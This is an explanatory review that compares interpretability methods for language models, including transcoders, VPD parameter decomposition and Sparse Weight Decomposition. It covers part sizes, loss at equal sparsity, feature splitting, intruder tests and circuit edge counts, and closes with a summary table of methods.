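Comparing a circuit-style method with a weight-based one on the same model means comparing explanations made of different kinds of parts. In the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD, their adversarial form of parameter decomposition, the parts differ in size by a factor of more than 200. The table leaves out biases.

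| Part | Numbers that define it |
|---|---|
| Unit of an ordinary transcoder | 768 + 768 = 1,536 |
| Unit of a cross-layer transcoder, first layer | 768 + 4 × 768 = 3,840 |
| VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix | 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 |
| Attention head | 4 × 768 × 128 = 393,216 |

Twenty transcoder units are a much shorter explanation than twenty attention heads. Counting the numbers in each explanation instead of its parts still doesn't make the lengths fully comparable. An MLP layer has two weight matrices, so a VPD explanation needs subcomponents from both, while one transcoder unit can stand in for a path through the whole layer.

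The methods also have different training goals. A standard transcoder learns to reproduce the output of one MLP layer, while VPD learns to preserve the output of the whole model when parts are missing. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) wanted to describe circuits through MLP layers in a way that holds across inputs. Transcoder units, unlike VPD's, don't have to add up to the original weights.

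This difference can change how many parts an explanation needs. Suppose a matrix multiplies every vector by 5, and the model stores three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is present, one transcoder unit is enough: it reads the feature and writes 5 times its direction, while the other two units read −0.5 and their ReLUs keep them off. But the weights of the three units add up to a matrix that multiplies by 7.5. VPD's parts must add up to the original matrix, so three equal parts along these directions can each have a strength of only 3.33. The first part then supplies 3.33 of the required 5 and the other two supply the remaining 1.67, so all three are needed. Someone who favours transcoders could count this against VPD, but a defender of VPD could reply that the matrix multiplies every direction by the same amount, so it has no separate operation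 for each feature.

### Loss at equal sparsity

Bushnaq and colleagues trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on their language model, replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. They counted active parts in three ways:

- parts per transcoder layer or weight matrix
- parts per reconstructed MLP output, which allows for VPD's two matrices per layer and for cross-layer units that write to several layers
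- the total count of numbers in the active parts

VPD lost less performance at equal sparsity under all three. However, its training directly rewards a good final output, and standard transcoder training doesn't. The researchers therefore trained additional transcoders to preserve the final output, measured by KL divergence as in VPD.

When several layers are replaced, each transcoder can read either the activations left by the earlier replacements, including their errors, or clean activations from the original model. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats per token, for ordinary transcoders trained in one setting and tested in both.

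| Method | Tested with errors passed on | Tested on clean activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when the transcoders are tested in the setting they were trained in. With 16 active units per layer, transcoders trained and tested on clean activations raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But they fail badly when tested in the other setting. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for each other's errors as well as imitating their own layers.

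That is a good argument against training transcoders on the final output, but not against standard ones, which learn only from their own layer. VPD's stability may also come partly from its training, which removes random and adversarial combinations of parts. Each set of transcoders was trained on only one setting, and training on a mixture might have made them more stable too. VPD also trained on more data, about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps, each with 64 texts of 512 tokens), while the transcoders trained on 500 million.

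A rougher comparison converts each method's loss into the share of the model's training compute that would give the same loss. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result for GPT-4, in which replacing one layer's activations with the output of a 16-million-unit sparse autoencoder gave a loss equivalent to using 10% of the training compute. VPD's figure was 8% to 27% with all 24 matrices decomposed. The measure depends on how long each model was trained relative to its size, so it is weak evidence about which method is better.

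### Feature splitting

A transcoder given more units often replaces one broad unit with several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. Suppose an MLP layer writes a vector a for any animal, adds a small correction c for cats and subtracts c for dogs. A transcoder with one unit for a and others for the corrections needs two active units for a cat or a dog. With one unit for a + c and another for a − c, it needs only one. The penalty on active units therefore favours splitting whenever the transcoder has spare units, and in the extreme case every training example could have its own unit.

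Splitting benefits VPD less, because the requirements that rule out a lookup table also apply here. If VPD made two half-strength copies of a subcomponent, the model would need both, and two full-strength copies would double the subcomponent's output whenever both were switched on.

The results fit this reasoning. When capacity grew eightfold, the number of live subcomponents in VPD stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, but the number of live transcoder units rose almost in proportion, from about 4,000 per dictionary to about 32,000.

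Bushnaq and colleagues also checked whether the additional transcoder units were new or just narrower copies. They counted two parts as a match if the cosine similarity between their write directions was above 0.5. In the smaller ordinary transcoder, 57% of units had more than one match in the larger one. In the smallest VPD run, 2.7% of parts had more than one match in the largest run.

The second figure exaggerates the difference. Even between VPD runs of the same size, the best match for a write direction averaged only 0.48, which is below the cutoff. Many subcomponents probably had no match above the cutoff, which limits how many could have had two. The reported results are similar with cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7, but the steady number of live subcomponents is better evidence.

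Standard transcoders were better than VPD at finding the same parts from different random starts. The average best-match similarity between units was 0.81 for ordinary transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. These figures fell to 0.44 and 0.35 when the transcoders were trained on the final output instead. For VPD's complete rank-one matrices, which combine a read and a write direction, the figure was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Although VPD doesn't find the same parts each time, it finds a stable number of them, whereas standard transcoders find as many units as the researcher allows.

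### The intruder test

In the intruder test, which Cao and colleagues also used, a language model gets five texts and has to pick the one on which a part isn't active. Random guessing scores 20% on average. A high score means the texts that activate the part have something recognisable in common. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as active if its causal importance was high enough.

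With values below 0.1 ignored, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the units of standard transcoders and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output. Without this cutoff, VPD scored much lower. The cutoff raises the loss only slightly, from 2.94 to 2.95.

However, a transcoder unit's activation comes from a single read direction, while causal importance comes from a separate transformer that reads activations from every layer and can look at later tokens. VPD's good score could partly reflect how well that transformer sorts texts. The test also checks only when a part is active, and two parts active on the same texts may do different things. VPD scored well here but only at chance level on a larger model in the tests by Cao and colleagues.

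### Sparse Weight Decomposition

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, takes the comparison to much larger models. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that contain mostly zeros, or fewer nonzero entries than the original:

W ≈ AB

Each unit reads a few inputs through a column of A and writes to a few outputs through a row of B. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix of ones has 16 connections, but a single unit that adds the four inputs and writes the sum to all four outputs computes the same outputs with 8 connections.

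The researcher fixes the total number of nonzero entries, and a program adjusts A and B in turn. By default, it minimises the average error on activations h from a small sample of text:

average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

A version that needs no text minimises ‖W − AB‖² instead, so it gives equal weight to input directions the model uses often and those it rarely uses. With either version, the researcher then ranks the units by their estimated effect on a task, as in attribution patching, and keeps the highest-ranked as the circuit.

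Yan and colleagues usually replaced only one MLP matrix in the model. They scored circuits by Q, the average margin between the logits of right and wrong answers, and removed units by setting them to their average activations. Sufficiency, which works like faithfulness, is Q with only the circuit's units divided by Q with all units. Necessity is how far Q falls without the circuit's units. If Q is 4 with all units, 3.6 with only the circuit's units and 1 without them, sufficiency is 0.9 and necessity is 3.

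To make the scores comparable, they chose versions of each method with nearly the same loss before pruning, aiming for differences of at most 0.001. The table shows how much text each version had used.

| Model | SWD | Transcoders | VPD with a local objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 tokens | 2.05 million | 4.19 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 tokens | 25.2 million | 16.8 million |
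| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 tokens | 67 or 134 million | 200 million |

SWD needs so little text because it starts from W, which already contains the function SWD has to reproduce. On Qwen3.5-27B, VPD and the wider transcoder matched the model less closely than SWD did, with losses 0.0023 and 0.0011 higher, respectively.

In all these models, SWD reached the same sufficiency and necessity with fewer active edges, meaning nonzero read and write weights in the selected units. Part of this advantage comes from the measure itself, because each SWD unit has fewer edges. On the "Greater-Than" task in GPT-2 small, with removed units set to zero, a transcoder needed 184,320 edges for full sufficiency and SWD needed 12,303. Each transcoder unit has 3,840 edges, so the transcoder used 48 units. An SWD unit at that sparsity has 768 edges on average, which suggests about 16 units. The 15-fold difference therefore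 comes from using roughly a third as many units, with a fifth as many edges per unit. This SWD version was sparser than the one with matched loss, and it raised the loss by 0.008, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder.

Yan and colleagues tested whether any factorisation would have helped by rewriting the same matrix exactly, using singular vectors and random directions. Both alternatives needed more edges than SWD, but their unit counts were competitive on the indirect-object task and in part of the docstring task, which involves completing Python documentation. Sparse connections therefore explain much of the saving in edges, but SWD also needed fewer units in most other comparisons.

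Another problem is that the transcoders in this setup replaced only the output matrix, whereas they normally replace a whole MLP layer, including its nonlinear step. When Yan and colleagues compared the methods on a whole MLP layer of GPT-2 small, SWD often needed fewer edges for the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive on several measures of sufficiency and in the number of units.

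### The missing contestant and the version without data

The circuit comparison leaves out the original VPD because it never reached the required loss on GPT-2 small, though Yan and colleagues trained it on up to 1.6 billion tokens. Training succeeded when they replaced the objective with one that reconstructs the matrix's own output. This fits with Cao and colleagues' finding that adding local reconstruction improved VPD.

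The revised version is a weak stand-in for VPD, though. Its objective leaves out the random and adversarial removals that are VPD's main claimed advantage, and on GPT-2 small it predicts causal importance with a single small layer instead of an eight-layer transformer. SWD's advantage over it doesn't show which method has parts that can be removed in any combination. The required loss also favours methods designed for close reconstruction, while VPD is designed to use fewer parts on each input at the expense of a higher loss.

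The version of SWD without text reproduced the weights better than the version that used text, but its higher loss showed that it reproduced the model's behaviour worse. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, its relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version that used text. Its units still gave usable circuits. On the docstring task, three units were enough for a sufficiency of 0.962, but the rest of the model was intact, so the high score may mean only that this matrix matters little for the task. Researchers still need prompts to rank the units and test the circuit.

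Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. Errors built up and the loss reached 3.90, but adjusting the nonzero values on more text lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse transformer with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, over 100 times as much text as SWD used. The count for SWD excludes the text used to train GPT-2, and the adjusted model no longer describes the original exactly.

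On the indirect-object task, removing the sparse model's circuit had almost no effect, while SWD's circuit remained effective. The comparison used only MLP neurons as units in the sparse model. GPT-2 small solves this task largely with attention heads, so the test may have excluded the most relevant parts of the sparse model.

There is less evidence that people can interpret SWD's units. A language model summarised the texts that most activated six of the highest-ranked units on the "Greater-Than" task, and four of the summaries involved numbers, quantities or measurements. Yan and colleagues warn that the units depend on settings such as sparsity and the choice of text, so they aren't a unique description of the model.

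### Who ran the comparisons

All these comparisons come from teams that developed one of the competing methods and knew that method best, so results that go against a team's interest deserve extra weight. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues report that standard transcoders are more consistent between runs and that VPD's lead disappears under matched objectives. Yan and colleagues report that transcoders are competitive on whole MLP layers.

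When they announced VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for models people care about. Tests by the two rival teams don't support this yet, but those tests covered only single matrices and may not have used the best settings.

Other studies address parts of the question. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP layers activate only a few of their 8,192 units at once, so the true units are known. Transcoders scored better than sparse autoencoders on every measure, even though each layer's output was exactly the sparse sum that a sparse autoencoder assumes. Researchers could score weight decompositions against the same units, but the comparison would favor transcoders because they have the same form as the MLP layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise",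 which suggests the units of the two approaches may overlap more than their training methods imply.

Transcoders are also further along in practical use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, finds circuits in Qwen-3 models with ready-made transcoders that have 163,840 units per layer.

No method is best on every measure in the table below. Patching, edge searches and attribution graphs belong to circuit analysis, and the other methods start from the weights. A large model in the last column doesn't mean that the method explained the whole model. Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku each cover a single prompt, and SWD replaced only one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B.

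| Method | Unit | Data needed | Scope of the claim | Strongest test passed | Largest model reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching by hand | attention head | paired prompts | one task | 26 heads alone keep 87% of the logit difference | GPT-2 small |
| Automated edge search | edge between heads and MLP layers | paired prompts | one task | recovers the true circuits of two compiled models | CodeLlama-13B |
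| Attribution graph | transcoder unit | text to train the transcoder, then one prompt | one input | changing units in the original model has most of the predicted effects | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Sign patterns | feature channel code | none after training | all inputs | recovers the formula behind the training data | networks with one hidden layer |
| Compact proof | any regularity in the weights | none after training | all inputs | guarantees about 95% accuracy | one-layer transformers |
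| Singular vectors | singular vector | none to label them | all inputs | edits improve classification without retraining | CLIP's image encoder |
| VPD | rank-one subcomponent | billions of tokens | all inputs, as far as the data represent them | a targeted version swaps two memorised associations | 67 million parameters, whole model |
| SWD | rank-one unit with sparse connections | none or a little text, then task prompts | one task | circuits are sufficient and necessary on new prompts | one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B; all attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small |
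| Weight-sparse training | neuron, channel or single weight | a full training run, then task prompts | one task | a circuit correctly predicts errors in the full model | tens of millions of nonzero weights |
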